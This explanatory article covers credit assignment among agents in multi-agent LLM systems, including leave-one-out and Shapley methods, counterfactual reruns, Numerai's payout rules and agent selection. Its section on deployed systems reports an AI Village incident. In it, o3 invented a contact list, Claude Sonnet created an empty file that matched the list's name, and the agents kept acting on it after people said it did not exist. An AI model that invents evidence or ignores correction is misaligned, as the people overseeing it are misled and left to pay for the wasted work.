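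The researchers weighted the sets in four ways, using leave-one-out, the Shapley value, the Owen value, which accounts for groups, and the Myerson value, which accounts for communication links. The teams had four or five workers, all running GPT-5.4. The workers acted independently, shared findings as peers, or reported to an orchestrator that assigned the work and wrote the final answer. In a hybrid structure, they had an orchestrator and direct links to each other. The tasks came from four benchmarks: crafting items in a version of Minecraft (PlanCraft), office work (WorkBench), research questions (BrowseComp-Plus) and competitive programming (LiveCodeBench). For each benchmark, the researchers used 100 tasks to calculate scores and 200 others to test whether acting on the scores helped.

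### Why removal favours orchestrators

Lu and colleagues compared the four changes by measuring how evenly the scores were distributed. A value of 1 means every agent's score is the same size, and a value near 0 means one agent has nearly all the credit or blame.

| Evenness of scores on PlanCraft | Independent | Peers | Orchestrator | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| removal | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
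| imagined removal | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| replacement | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| prompt improvement | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

In teams with an orchestrator, removing agents to measure credit concentrates it on the orchestrator, while replacing them spreads it almost evenly. In an earlier version of the paper, which used other models, a team with an orchestrator completed 39% of its WorkBench tasks. The orchestrator's leave-one-out credit was also about 39 percentage points, so the team completed essentially no tasks without it. When another model took over the role, the orchestrator's credit was only about 6 points. In the hybrid team, its credit went from about 36 points with removal to −4 with replacement, so the substitute did slightly better, although 4 points is only two of the 50 tasks.

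The orchestrator in these teams can't use any of the tools that act on the task. It plans, sends messages, decides when to stop and writes the answer. Removing it therefore measures how much the team depends on having an orchestrator, while replacing it measures how well this model does the job. Lu and colleagues make the same criticism of HiveMind, in which Xia and colleagues assign a value of zero to every coalition without the trader. That rule combines the trader's skill with the fact that no other agent can trade. C3's objection to deleting messages, described earlier, is similar, because deletion measures the value of hearing from an agent at all together with the value of what it wrote.

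### Replacing the model and keeping the role

Some researchers replace components instead of removing them. *Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this to assign credit to four modules of a single agent, which plan, reason, act and reflect. A small model, Llama3-8B, fills every role by default, and the model under test replaces it in each of the 16 possible combinations of roles. The modules' Shapley values add up to the total gain over using the small model in every role. A module that never does better than the small model gets no credit, however necessary its role is.

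Replacement is useful for deciding where a cheaper model will do. The earlier version of *Agents That Matter* tested this on MetaGPT, a simulated software company whose agents ran GPT-4o-mini. Using Qwen3 Coder as the product manager raised the share of programming problems solved by 22 points, but using it as the architect lowered the share by 16. Replacing the product manager, project manager and engineer together raised the share from 62% to 79% and cut the use of GPT-4o-mini by 38%. Removing the three agents that used the most tokens, including the architect, instead lowered the share to 39%. Qwen3 Coder specialises in programming, so the gains partly reflect its strengths, not just the weaknesses of the agents it replaced.

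The choice of substitute also changes the ranking. Lu and colleagues repeated the PlanCraft test with five substitute models, ranging from 3 to 32 billion parameters. Replacing one agent usually changed success by only a few points. Replacing three agents with Llama-3.1-8B left success close to its original level, while replacing them with the larger Qwen3-32B or either of two smaller Qwen3 models lowered it by 5 to 6 points. The smallest substitute, Llama-3.2-3B, did almost nothing useful, so replacing an agent with it was much like removing the agent.

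### Asking a judge to imagine the removal

*Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection* (Cui, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate the effect of removing an agent from a debate without rerunning the debate. After the debate ends, each remaining agent reconsiders its answer while disregarding that agent's responses. For a debate with T rounds and N agents, the computation needed to evaluate one agent then grows with N instead of T × N².

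In teams of three to five agents, the shortcut moved the team's score in the same direction as an actual removal in 14 of 18 comparisons. It was less reliable for the size of the change. In one team of three agents writing biographies, removing a strong agent lowered accuracy from 59.5% to 46.8%, but the shortcut lowered it only to 55.9%.

Lu and colleagues tested a version in which a single judge predicts the result for the whole team. On PlanCraft, the predictions were wrong for 30% to 52% of individual tasks, mostly because the judge expected success where the smaller team failed. They also compared predicted and actual success rates for every coalition using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. GPT-5-mini scored 0.78 for teams of peers but −15.6 for teams with an orchestrator. GPT-5.4, a stronger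 model, did worse on both, scoring −10.2 and −39.5. Standard techniques for improving judges didn't consistently help.

The judge's estimates are optimistic, probably because of what it reads. When the fund wants to know how C would have done without scout A, the judge reads a trace that includes messages C wrote after reading A's report. It has to ignore the report and also work out which of C's ideas came from it. The test doesn't directly refute Cui and colleagues' method, because their agents produce new answers and their debates don't involve acting in a simulated world.

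Leave-one-out scores for PlanCraft cost about $3 with a judge and $213 with actual removals. But when the researchers removed the agent that the judge rated most dispensable, success fell in 11 of 16 combinations of benchmark and team structure. When they chose the agent using actual removals, success stayed the same or rose in 12 of the 16, and token use fell by up to a third.

### When leave-one-out is enough

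Leave-one-out needs seven versions of a six-agent team, compared with 63 for the Shapley value. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the methods that use many coalitions took 2.2 to 11.9 times as many tokens as leave-one-out. The ratio was lowest for removal, where small coalitions use few tokens, and highest for replacement on WorkBench, where every coalition is a full team. The cost ratio in that case was smaller ($282 compared with $53) because many of the agents ran on a cheap substitute.

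Leave-one-out and Shapley often ranked the agents similarly. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.82 when agents were removed and 0.62 when they were replaced. In further tests with other models, both methods put the same agent first in 39 of 47 settings. They agreed most in teams with an orchestrator, where one agent clearly stood out.

Small differences in ranking also had little practical effect. Lu and colleagues changed the highest-ranked agent, then the top two, and so on until they had changed the whole team, and averaged the success rates. Leave-one-out rankings did only 0.4 percentage points worse than Shapley rankings. This average makes the methods look somewhat closer than they are, because it includes the original team and the fully changed team, which are the same for any ranking. Whether agents were removed, replaced or given better prompts made a much larger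 difference, partly because a team with every agent removed can't succeed.

Duplicate agents can make the two methods give completely different results. Suppose the fund earned 90 with either one scout or two, and a fourth agent, D, added 5 by timing the trade whenever C had a lead.

| Agent | Leave-one-out credit | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| scout A | 0 | 15.4 |
| scout B | 0 | 15.4 |
| synthesiser C | 95 | 62.1 |
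| timing agent D | 5 | 2.1 |

Leave-one-out ranks D above both scouts, but the Shapley value ranks it below them. As with the original scouts, leave-one-out is the right guide for a fund that will drop exactly one agent, but not for one that may drop two. Jiang and colleagues excluded teams with cloned agents from their main comparison because the result would mostly have shown this weakness.

Duplicate agents may also explain some of the WorkBench results. In the earlier version of *Agents That Matter*, the team includes two agents with identical tools for handling customers and email, which duplicate each other when no orchestrator coordinates them. When agents were removed, the correlation between leave-one-out and Shapley rankings on WorkBench was only 0.50 for independent agents and 0.10 for peers. Lu and colleagues attribute the low agreement to team performance so close to its ceiling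 that the workers' contributions were hard to tell apart, a pattern that redundant agents could also produce.

### Choosing which prompt to improve

HiveMind rewrites the prompt of the agent with the lowest removal-based Shapley value. In Xia and colleagues' tests on four technology stocks, the team's returns were higher with rewriting than without it for every stock, in both a rising and a falling market. With Nvidia in the falling market, for instance, the team lost 21.8% with rewriting and 41.7% without it. But they did not compare this with rewriting some other agent's prompt, so the results don't show that the agent with the lowest Shapley value was the right one to choose.

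Credit may be a poor guide to which agent's prompt to improve. A scout may have low credit because the other scout finds the same leads, and a better prompt won't change that. An indispensable synthesiser may have high credit despite a poor prompt. The fund in the opening example would gain 15 from improving C, the agent with the highest credit.

Lu and colleagues therefore calculated credit for the prompt change itself. After an optimiser had rewritten every agent's prompt, they gave one agent at a time its new prompt and measured how much the team's success changed. Choosing one to three agents this way beat HiveMind's rule on all four benchmarks, by 2 to 6 percentage points on average. On WorkBench, a new prompt for the top-ranked agent added 11 points, compared with 4 for the agent chosen by HiveMind's rule. New prompts for the top two agents added 15 points, and new prompts for all of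 them added 18.

Shapley values for the same prompt changes led to almost the same results but took four to six times as many tokens. In 8 of 14 settings, success was highest when at least one agent still had its old prompt, so some of the rewritten prompts made the team worse.

With this method, an operator has to write all the new prompts before measuring what each one adds, so the credit shows which prompts to install but not which agent's prompt to rewrite first. HiveMind's rule is less accurate, but it picks an agent before any new prompts are written.

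### A medical team with two scores

Credit also depends on which outcome the operator measures. Lu and colleagues examined this with MDTeamGPT, a team of agents that imitates a hospital consultation. A primary care doctor assigns the patient to specialists, who discuss the case for up to six rounds. A lead physician organises their opinions and records where they agree or conflict. One reviewer stores the reasoning for later cases, and another checks the final advice for safety and ethics.

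The detailed figures come from the earlier version of the paper, in which all the agents ran GPT-5-mini. The researchers replaced the model behind one role at a time and measured the effect on two tests. They used 100 questions from MedQA, which tests diagnosis and medical knowledge in the style of the US licensing exam, and 200 from MedEthicsQA, which tests reasoning about medical ethics. Half of the MedEthicsQA questions were open-ended, and a language model graded those answers.

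The agents' rankings for diagnostic accuracy and ethics were almost opposite. The specialists ranked highest for accuracy and the safety reviewer lowest, while the safety reviewer ranked highest for ethics. Keeping the original model for the specialists, rather than the substitute, raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points but lowered the ethics score by 6. Keeping it for the safety reviewer barely changed accuracy and raised the ethics score by 8.

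The researchers then replaced the model in the three roles where the original seemed to lower the ethics score and add little to accuracy: the specialists, the primary care doctor and the reviewer that stores reasoning.

| | Ethics score | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| original team | 73.3% | 93.3% |
| three roles on another model | 76.5% | 91.7% |

GPT-5-mini's token use fell by 79% on the ethics questions and 53% on the diagnostic ones. Removing three agents instead of replacing their models lowered the ethics score to 69.9%. So it can be worth replacing an agent's model but keeping the agent in its role, even when both choices are judged by the same score.

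The reversal is less certain than the ethics scores. The specialists' 1.6-point lead in accuracy is fewer than two questions out of 100, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy ranking is not very informative, because the team's MedQA accuracy was about the same whichever agents they removed. The differences in ethics are larger, at 12 to 16 questions out of 200. The current version of the paper describes the two kinds of contribution as "often decoupled", which the evidence supports better than a full reversal.

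Still, an operator who looked only at diagnostic accuracy would have had no reason to value the safety reviewer. These two scores also don't cover everything that matters in a medical team. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) argues that accuracy alone doesn't show how such a team reaches its answers, and tracks where errors enter the discussion and how they persist.

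### Which disagreements remain

An agent's contribution is defined only relative to a stated alternative and a stated measure. Someone who calls the orchestrator the most important agent and someone who calls it the best place to save money can both be right, because the first is thinking of removing it and the second of using a cheaper model. When an operator is choosing between specific changes, the decision determines the alternative, and any remaining disagreement is mostly about the accuracy of the estimate.

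Deciding payment is harder, because there is no particular change to evaluate. C's supplier could ask for a share based on the 100 that the fund would lose without any synthesiser. The fund could reply that it would lose only 3 by using a substitute. Both figures are correct, and an experiment can't settle which one to use, because the choice is a question of fairness or bargaining power.

Credit also can't determine how much each measure should count, so someone has to choose the weights. If the hospital team's operator adds the two scores, diagnostic accuracy has to count nearly four times as much as ethics before the specialists' original model is worth keeping.

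Even removal is ambiguous in some teams. Lu and colleagues studied teams of four to six agents with fixed roles. But if the fund had an orchestrator that created another scout when scout A was removed, removing A would amount to replacing it. A's credit would then depend on whether the fund let the orchestrator create the replacement.

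## Outcomes that happen once, in the world

Once an operator has chosen what to replace an agent with, it still has to find out how the run would have ended. For a mathematics problem, it can run the agents again and grade the new answer. But a trade, a medical treatment or a product launch happens only once, and its result may take months to arrive and may depend largely on luck.

Learning from outcomes alone is slow because of luck and delay. Suppose the profit on the fund's trades has a standard deviation of 50, and a better prompt for synthesiser C would add 10 on average. To measure that difference with a standard error of 5, the fund would need 200 trades with each prompt. At one trade a week, those 400 trades would take almost eight years, and the market and the models would have changed long before then.

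### When a rerun is valid

C3, the method that restores a trace and changes one message, comes with a test of whether the rerun shows what would really have happened. Chen and colleagues compare restarting from the trace with restarting from the true state of the whole system. For any message the operator might insert, the later messages and the final reward must have the same probabilities either way. This leads to three cases:

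- **Recorded.** The trace contains everything that affects the rest of the run, including tool results, memory contents and routing decisions, and the operator restores all of it. The only remaining error is sampling noise.
- **Resampled.** Some part of the system is genuinely random, and the rerun draws it again from the same distribution. The credit is still correct on average, but noisier.
- **Hidden state.** Something that affects the rest of the run is neither in the trace nor drawn again. The credit could be wrong by any amount, and more reruns won't help.

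The burden of proof is on the operator. Chen and colleagues treat a system as having hidden state unless somebody can show otherwise.

The test applies to one decision at a time, so part of a chain can pass even if the whole chain doesn't. For example, the fund could store every page its scouts read and then rerun C with a different report from scout A. But if A searches the live web again a month later, it may find news of the price rise it was supposed to predict, and the rerun will make A look much better than it was.

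After C trades, the missing information is about the market, not the agents. If C would have bought half as many shares, the fund can calculate the profit from recorded prices, as long as C's order was too small to move them. If C would have made an offer to a private seller, no record shows whether the seller would have accepted. A hospital has the same problem with a treatment it didn't give, and a company with a product it didn't launch. They have to model the world or compare many similar cases, so the credit they assign is only as good as the model or comparison.

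### Separating skill from luck

Even a valid rerun can be very noisy. If every later agent makes new random choices, the difference between two runs reflects both the changed decision and chance variation in everything that followed.

*Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) reduces this noise by replaying the alternative under the same random events. A language model picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it assigns. One way to do this is to add a random number to each candidate token's score and pick the token with the highest total. If the operator saves and reuses those random numbers, the model will make the same choices whenever it reads the same text.

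TWICE goes back to one decision, has the model make a different one, and reuses the original random numbers for all later turns. It labels the numbers by turn, line and position, so a longer message doesn't shift the ones that later turns use. The decision's credit is the original outcome minus the outcome of this rerun, the "twin".

Suppose A's report gives the fund a 60% chance of a successful trade, and an alternative report would give it 50%. The table compares independent reruns with twins in the ideal case, where the worse report never succeeds when the better one fails:

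| | Independent reruns | Ideal twins |
|---|---|---|
| only A's report succeeds | 30% | 10% |
| only the alternative succeeds | 20% | 0% |
| both have the same result | 50% | 90% |
| variance of the difference | 0.49 | 0.09 |

Both methods give the right average difference of 10 percentage points, but with independent reruns, the worse report does better in two out of every five disagreements. Surio and colleagues prove that twins multiply the variance by 1 − ρ, where ρ measures how closely the paired outcomes move together and is about 0.82 in this example. Twins help most when the effect is small. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of independent reruns needed to detect it, but only doubles the number of twins if they stay closely matched.

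The researchers tested TWICE on a single agent that answers questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. The credit TWICE assigned had the wrong sign in 6.9% of cases, compared with 21.7% for independent reruns. After training with TWICE, a model with 3 billion parameters averaged 42.7% on seven benchmarks. It averaged 40.3% with a method that used independent reruns and the same number of tokens, and 37.4% with GRPO, which gives every step in a run the same credit. TWICE also chooses which decisions to rerun, so shared randomness may not explain the whole improvement.

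The search tool and the grader in this test always gave the same response to the same input, so all the randomness came from the model. An operator can make a web search behave this way by storing and reusing its results. If a tool remains random, the credit is still correct on average, but some of the noise returns. Twins can't recover hidden state. They also require control over how the model picks its tokens, which a company that sells access to a model may not provide.

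#### Counterfactual Shapley credit

A twin changes one decision, but an outcome usually depends on several. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) considers each group of actions in a run. It replaces those actions with ones the agent might typically have taken, keeps the original luck wherever the situation hasn't changed, and measures how much the outcome drops. The Shapley formula then divides the total drop among the actions.

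Their main example contrasts skill with luck and is easy to adapt to the fund. Suppose A picks one of two markets, and C then decides whether to buy. In the steady market, the fund earns 100 if C buys and 0 otherwise. In the coin-toss market, it earns 100 or 0 with equal probability, whatever C does. For now, both agents choose at random.

| What happened | Profit | A's credit | C's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
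| steady market, C buys | 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| steady market, C doesn't buy | 0 | −12.5 | −37.5 |
| coin-toss market, fund wins | 100 | 25 | 0 |
| coin-toss market, fund loses | 0 | −25 | 0 |

In the first row, redrawing A's choice alone would lower the expected profit from 100 to 75, because A would pick the coin-toss market half the time. Redrawing C's choice alone would lower it to 50, and so would redrawing both. A therefore accounts for a loss of 25 if redrawn first and 0 if redrawn second, which averages 12.5. C accounts for a loss of 50 if redrawn first and 25 if redrawn second, which averages 37.5.

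C correctly gets no credit for a lucky win, whereas a team reward would have credited it for beating the average profit by 50. But A's credit still depends on the coin, and for the same choice of market it can be 25 one day and −25 another. These credits cancel out over many runs, but a fund that trades once gets only one of them. Because the method measures whether an action caused the result, it can give credit for a bad bet that caused a good result.

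In a simulated version with 100 steps, Li and colleagues added moderate random noise to each reward and found that their method learned more reliably than every alternative they tested. Two standard training methods failed completely. Without the noise, several ordinary methods did as well or better, so the extra calculation mainly helps when luck is a large part of the outcome.

The credit an action gets still depends on what replaces it. In a 13-step puzzle, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. When the replacement actions were random, all the steps got similar credit, because each had to be right. When the replacement actions came from an agent that could already navigate, the steps after the door got almost no credit. The credit went to getting the key, opening the door and the earlier moves that the navigator would have got wrong.

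The method also needs a rule for which random events would have stayed the same if an agent had acted differently. Li and colleagues draw new random events whenever the action or the situation differs from the real run. As with Triantafyllou and colleagues' analysis of sepsis treatment, observed outcomes can't show whether this is right. Suppose a patient responds badly to a drug because of a condition missing from the records. A simulated switch to another drug would draw a new response, as if the patient might not have the condition, even though the patient would still have it.

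### How attribution fails in deployed systems

The methods above assume that an operator has a complete trace and wants to find the effect of a particular decision. Deployed systems may not meet either condition. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes three ways attempts to find the responsible agent can fail.

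The records may be missing or scattered, because each agent has its own context and agents can influence one another without sending a message. In mid-2025, four agents in an experiment called the AI Village were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name in the shared file system. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Over four days, the four agents each spent more than eight hours looking for the list, even though people repeatedly told them that it didn't exist. Someone who read only the messages could miss how the file prolonged the mistake. A record of who created each file, and on what evidence, would have made this much easier to see.

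Gaps in the records are especially likely between organisations. If the fund buys A's reports from a supplier, the supplier's log may end where the fund's log begins, with no shared identifier to connect them. Reid and colleagues recommend giving every agent a persistent identity and keeping a shared log that nobody can secretly alter, in which each organisation signs the entries for its own agents. An organisation can't later deny having vouched for an entry it signed, though the signature doesn't prove that the action took place.

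Even complete records may not show which step was decisive. In the failure-attribution studies, experts and language models had full traces and still often disagreed about which step was at fault, so Reid and colleagues seem too optimistic in treating this as a matter of better record-keeping.

In other cases there is no decisive step. Suppose that 1,000 shopping agents all switch to the seller with the lowest price. The surge in demand leads that seller to raise its price, so the agents all switch again, and the market becomes unstable even though each agent is doing its job. If any 600 of them would have caused the same disruption, removing any one agent changes nothing, so every agent gets zero leave-one-out blame. The Shapley value gives each agent a thousandth of the blame, which is no more useful for fixing the problem. A better remedy is to change the market, for example by adding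 a delay between an agent's decision and its purchase. For cases like this, Reid and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which people or roles are accountable, so that accountability doesn't depend on finding a culprit afterwards.

### Numerai's payouts

The hedge fund Numerai pays outside contributors for predictions about shares, so it has to assign credit for real outcomes that happen once. Numerai's *NumerCon 2026* reports that thousands of models submit predictions. Contributors can stake NMR, Numerai's cryptocurrency, on their models. Numerai combines the predictions into a stake-weighted average, called the Meta Model, which guides its trading. It pays contributors more NMR for good scores and destroys, or "burns", part of their stake for bad ones. The credit a model receives in one round can therefore change its influence in later rounds.

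The contributors are people, but they increasingly use AI agents. Numerai now offers tools for building agents that run the whole research process.

#### Taking market returns as fixed

Numerai can calculate what would have happened with different weights because it treats market returns as fixed. The return on a portfolio is

portfolio return = Σ (share of the portfolio in each stock × that stock's return)

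Suppose the fund has 60% of its money in stock X, which rises by 10%, and 40% in stock Y, which falls by 5%. It earns 6 − 2 = 4%. If the split would have been even without one of the models, the fund would have earned 5 − 2.5 = 2.5%, so that model contributed 1.5 percentage points. The unpredictable price changes are the same in both calculations, much like the shared random events in TWICE.

In Chen and colleagues' terms, this is the recorded case, provided the fund's own trades don't affect prices. That assumption becomes less realistic as a fund grows, especially for small companies, because buying large amounts of their shares pushes up the price.

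Fixed returns make it possible to calculate what a model added in a particular round, but the model may still have been right by chance.

#### From leave-one-out to residuals

Numerai's first version of Meta Model Contribution (MMC) was a contributor's leave-one-out credit in the Meta Model. This credit depends on the size of the stake as well as the quality of the predictions. Suppose the total stake is 100, and two models make identical predictions with stakes of 10 and 1. Removing the model with the larger stake moves the average 11 times as far as removing the other. When Numerai tried leave-one-out again in 2022, with its portfolio's returns as the outcome, it listed this dependence on stake among the method's faults. Models with small stakes got almost no credit, and models with no stake got none, however good they were. The scores also depended on what the fund already held, because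 trading limits affected which portfolio it could move to.

Numerai's *MMC(2)* replaced removal with a residual. It subtracts the part of a model's predictions that the Meta Model already explains and scores what is left. If p is the model's predictions and m is the Meta Model, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and y is the target that the predictions are trying to match, then

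MMC = cov(p, y) − ρ × cov(m, y)

where cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities move together, and ρ is the correlation between p and m. Suppose the Meta Model's covariance with the target is 0.025:

| Submission | Covariance with target | Correlation with Meta Model | MMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| accurate, but similar to the others | 0.030 | 0.8 | 0.010 |
| less accurate, but more original | 0.020 | 0.2 | 0.015 |
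| a copy of the Meta Model | 0.025 | 1 | 0 |

The less accurate model gets more credit because it adds more that the fund doesn't already have. A model's own stake no longer appears in the formula, although a very large stake still lowers the model's score by pulling the Meta Model towards it. To limit this effect, Numerai calculated the Meta Model from random samples of contributors.

#### True Contribution

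MMC measured how well the predictions matched a target, but the fund doesn't trade the Meta Model directly. An optimiser turns it into a portfolio and limits certain risks, so some of what contributors predict never affects a trade. A contributor could earn large payouts for predictions that had little effect on the portfolio.

In March 2022, Numerai introduced True Contribution, which used the returns of the optimised portfolio as the outcome. To avoid the faults of leave-one-out, it measured how quickly those returns would change if a model's stake increased slightly:

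True Contribution = ∂(portfolio return) / ∂(model's stake)

This is the idea behind influence functions, with stakes in place of the weights on training examples. One calculation scores every model, whereas leave-one-out needs a new portfolio for each. Models with identical predictions get the same score whatever their stakes, and a model with no stake can still get a score. The calculation has to pass through the optimiser, so Numerai used software that can differentiate the solution to an optimisation problem.

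Numerai repeated the calculation 100 times, each time setting a random half of the stakes to zero, and averaged the results. This reduced the influence of large stakes and allowed for models dropping in and out. When Numerai repeated the whole process, the new scores were 99.5% correlated with the old ones. The scores were about 90% correlated with the plain gradient. Numerai also started each calculation from an empty portfolio and removed the limit on trading, so that the scores didn't depend on what the fund already held. True Contribution was therefore based on a portfolio the fund could plausibly have held rather than the one it traded.

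#### The return to MMC

Less than two years later, Numerai stopped paying for True Contribution. Its 2023 proposal, *Changing Scoring & Payouts Again To MMC Only*, called the measure a black box tied to particular optimiser settings. Numerai ran two funds with different settings, which also changed over time, and the size of the funds affected the scores too.

Another problem was that contributors could choose which score to stake on. Many large stakers chose plain correlation with the target (CORR), so they lost little even when their True Contribution was persistently negative. The average return on stakes was 30.65% in a year when the fund performed poorly. One contributor calculated that the 50 largest stakes controlled 63.3% of the Meta Model, and the 33 of those with below-average returns controlled 48.7%. If payouts depend on the wrong score or adjust too slowly, poor models can keep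 most of the influence for years.

Numerai planned to pay only for MMC. Some contributors objected that everyone would then chase whatever the Meta Model currently lacked, with nothing to keep the whole group accurate. The rule that took effect on 2 January 2024 kept some reward for accuracy:

payout score = 0.5 × CORR + 2 × MMC

Numerai said it returned to MMC because MMC was more stable than True Contribution, contributors could calculate it themselves, and the fund had performed most steadily while paying for it. The fund's performance is weak evidence for MMC because markets and models also changed from one period to the next.

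The revived MMC is also a gradient. Numerai's founder, Richard Craib, had asked how much the Meta Model's correlation with the target would change if a model's stake rose slightly, and this turned out to match the residual score. So in 2024 Numerai mainly changed the outcome, not the way it assigned credit. True Contribution used portfolio returns, while MMC used a target that by then included most of the optimiser's adjustments. The new outcome was a little further from what the fund earns, but easier for contributors to learn from. Wolpert and Tumer's two requirements for a reward involve the same trade-off.

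Contributors had also worried that MMC penalizes originality when the Meta Model does badly, and it can. If the Meta Model's covariance with the target is −0.02, a model with a covariance of −0.01 and a correlation of 0.2 with the Meta Model gets −0.01 + 0.004 = −0.006. That is worse than the 0 it would get for copying the Meta Model, even though its predictions were better. But the score is a correct measure of the model's marginal effect. Combining two different signals cancels some of their noise, which helps when both are right but makes the result more consistently wrong when both are wrong.

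Numerai used the explicit gradient again for a year in Signals, its sister tournament. In *Signals Alpha, MPC, and Turnover*, Numerai announced that from September 2025, payouts would depend partly on how a small change in a model's stake affected the combined portfolio's score. In August 2026, it announced a simpler contribution score to replace the gradient (Numerai, 2026).

#### The payout rule now

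Numerai changed the main tournament's rule three times in 2026:

| Rounds starting from | Payout score |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | 0.75 × CORR + 2.25 × MMC |
| 28 August 2026 | 3 × CORR + 15 × MMC, over 60 days |
| 6 November 2026 | 8 × NCORR + 32 × NMMC, over 60 days |

NCORR and NMMC are versions of CORR and MMC that first remove the part of the predictions explained by a set of known risks. According to Numerai's *Staking*, the current score is the return on the stake, capped at a 200% gain and a 100% loss. For example, a model with an NCORR of 0.01 and an NMMC of 0.005 scores 0.08 + 0.16 = 0.24, so a stake of 10 NMR earns 2.4 NMR.

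The rules also include a penalty, scheduled to start on 14 November, for predictions that change too much from one submission to the next, since following them would require too much trading. A contributor keeps this fraction of any gain:

fraction kept = min(1, 2 / (1 + e^(10 × (churn − 0.1))))

where churn measures how much the predictions have changed. At a churn of 0.2, the contributor keeps about 54%, so the 2.4 NMR becomes 1.3. Losses stay the same. The penalty takes account of a cost that the contribution scores miss, because they judge each round's predictions separately.

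Delay and luck are still problems. According to Numerai's *Scoring*, a 60-day score becomes final about 12 weeks after the round. Someone who stakes on every round therefore has money in 64 unfinished rounds at once. Numerai acknowledges that random predictions will sometimes score well and gives this as a reason to require stakes. Contributors who risk their own money presumably believe in their models, but they may be wrong.

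Numerai ranks models by their average score over a year, which reduces the effect of luck. But neighbouring rounds overlap so much that their scores depend on nearly the same market returns. A model can receive more than 200 scores in a year, but the year contains only about four separate 60-day periods.

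## Which agents the credit keeps

Numerai's payouts affect who influences its later trades. Operators of agent chains can go further and use credit to decide which agents to copy, fund or remove. Selecting agents this way makes credit errors more harmful. A fund that overpays an agent's supplier by 10 loses that amount once, whereas the harm from removing the wrong agent recurs in every later run.

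### How much selection can gain

In 1970, George Price published an equation that splits any change in a population's average into two parts. For a population of agents, it is

change in average contribution = Cov(w, z) + average of (w × Δz)

where z is an agent's true contribution and w is the number of places that the agent and its copies fill in the next generation, divided by the average number. Cov is the covariance. Δz is the difference between an agent's copies and the agent itself. The first term is selection, which raises the average if agents that contribute more also get more places. The second is transmission, which covers changes made in copying, for example when somebody rewrites the prompt of each new copy. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains that transmission simply means everything that doesn't come from changes in how common things are.

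Credit appears in neither term. It can improve the average through selection only by determining which agents get more places, and only to the extent that it correlates with true contribution.

Suppose that an operator has many agents for the same role, and their true contributions have a standard deviation of 10. The operator keeps the tenth with the highest credit and fills all the places with exact copies of them. For a kept agent w is 10, for the others it is 0, and the transmission term is zero. The covariance is then the average contribution of the kept agents minus the average of all the agents. If credit and contribution are normally distributed,

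gain = 1.755 × r × 10

where r is the correlation between credit and contribution, and 1.755 is how many standard deviations the top tenth of a normal distribution lies above the mean, on average. Perfect credit would raise the average contribution by about 17.5. A correlation of 0.7 raises it by 12.3 and a correlation of 0.3 by only 5.3. If the correlation is negative, selection makes the agents worse, and stricter selection makes them worse faster.

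Later rounds gain less unless copying introduces new differences, because the kept agents' contributions vary less. At a correlation of 0.7, the standard deviation of those contributions is only about 7.7.

Copies may also fail to inherit what earned the original its credit. *The 'algebra of evolution'*, a study of body mass in wild birds, explains that a trait's change in the next generation depends on the covariance between fitness and the inherited part of the trait. If half of the kept agents' lead of 12.3 came from the tasks they happened to receive, their copies would beat the old average by only about 6 on new tasks.

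### Random error and bias

Two credit rules can have the same correlation with contribution and still lead to different teams. If credit from one run has a correlation of 0.3 because of luck, the luck must have a standard deviation of about 32. Averaging ten independent runs reduces the standard deviation to about 10 and raises the correlation to 0.7. With 100 runs, the correlation reaches 0.95.

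Now suppose luck plays no part, but the credit rule overrates agents that are visible, work late in the chain or write a lot. If this bias also has a standard deviation of 10 and is unrelated to contribution, the correlation between credit and contribution is again about 0.7. But more runs don't help, because the rule overrates the same agents every time. Keeping the top tenth by credit raises the average contribution by about 12 and the average bias by about the same amount. Average credit therefore rises by about 25, but half of that increase is bias.

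The result is worse if the agents that stand out also contribute less. With a bias of 20 and a correlation of −0.6 between bias and contribution, keeping the top tenth lowers the average contribution by about 2. Discounting could bias credit towards agents that work late, and reading the trace could bias it towards agents that others quote.

*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* distinguishes bias from noise in training when several agents write answers, a router chooses one, and only that answer earns a reward. Giving the reward to every agent is correct on average but noisy, like any team reward. Rewarding only the chosen agent is biased, because if A wins a task worth 10 that B would have solved just as well, A's reward rises by 10 even though the outcome doesn't change. The paper proves that the bias equals the reward an agent takes from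 its competitors. Crediting agents for their marginal contribution avoids this bias and can reduce the noise. In a test with nine agents, it led to faster learning than the shared reward.

### When correct credits choose the wrong team

Even accurate credits can lead to a bad choice, because each one describes a single agent but the operator is choosing a group. Suppose each of the fund's agents costs 15 to run, so the fund drops every agent whose leave-one-out credit is below 15. The credits are 10 for each scout and 100 for synthesiser C. The fund drops both scouts, and the outcome falls from 100 to 0. Each scout's credit measured only the loss from removing that scout while the other stayed.

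Rescoring after each removal prevents this. Once A is removed, B is the only scout, and its credit rises from 10 to 90. The fund keeps B and C, earns 90 and saves A's cost of 15, so it is better off by 5.

The Shapley value gives each scout 18.3, so an operator using it with the same cutoff would have kept both. But the Shapley value can fail when an operator has room for only a few agents. Suppose A and B are duplicates, worth 60 whether the operator keeps one or both, and a third agent, D, always adds 25.

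| Agent | Shapley value | Leave-one-out credit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 0 |
| D | 25 | 25 |

The two agents with the highest Shapley values, A and B, earn 60 together, while A and D would have earned 85. Rescoring helps here too. After choosing A, the operator measures what each remaining agent would add to A, which is 0 for B and 25 for D, and chooses D. Leave-one-out gives no credit to A or its duplicates, so an operator who kept only agents with positive credit would keep D alone and earn 25.

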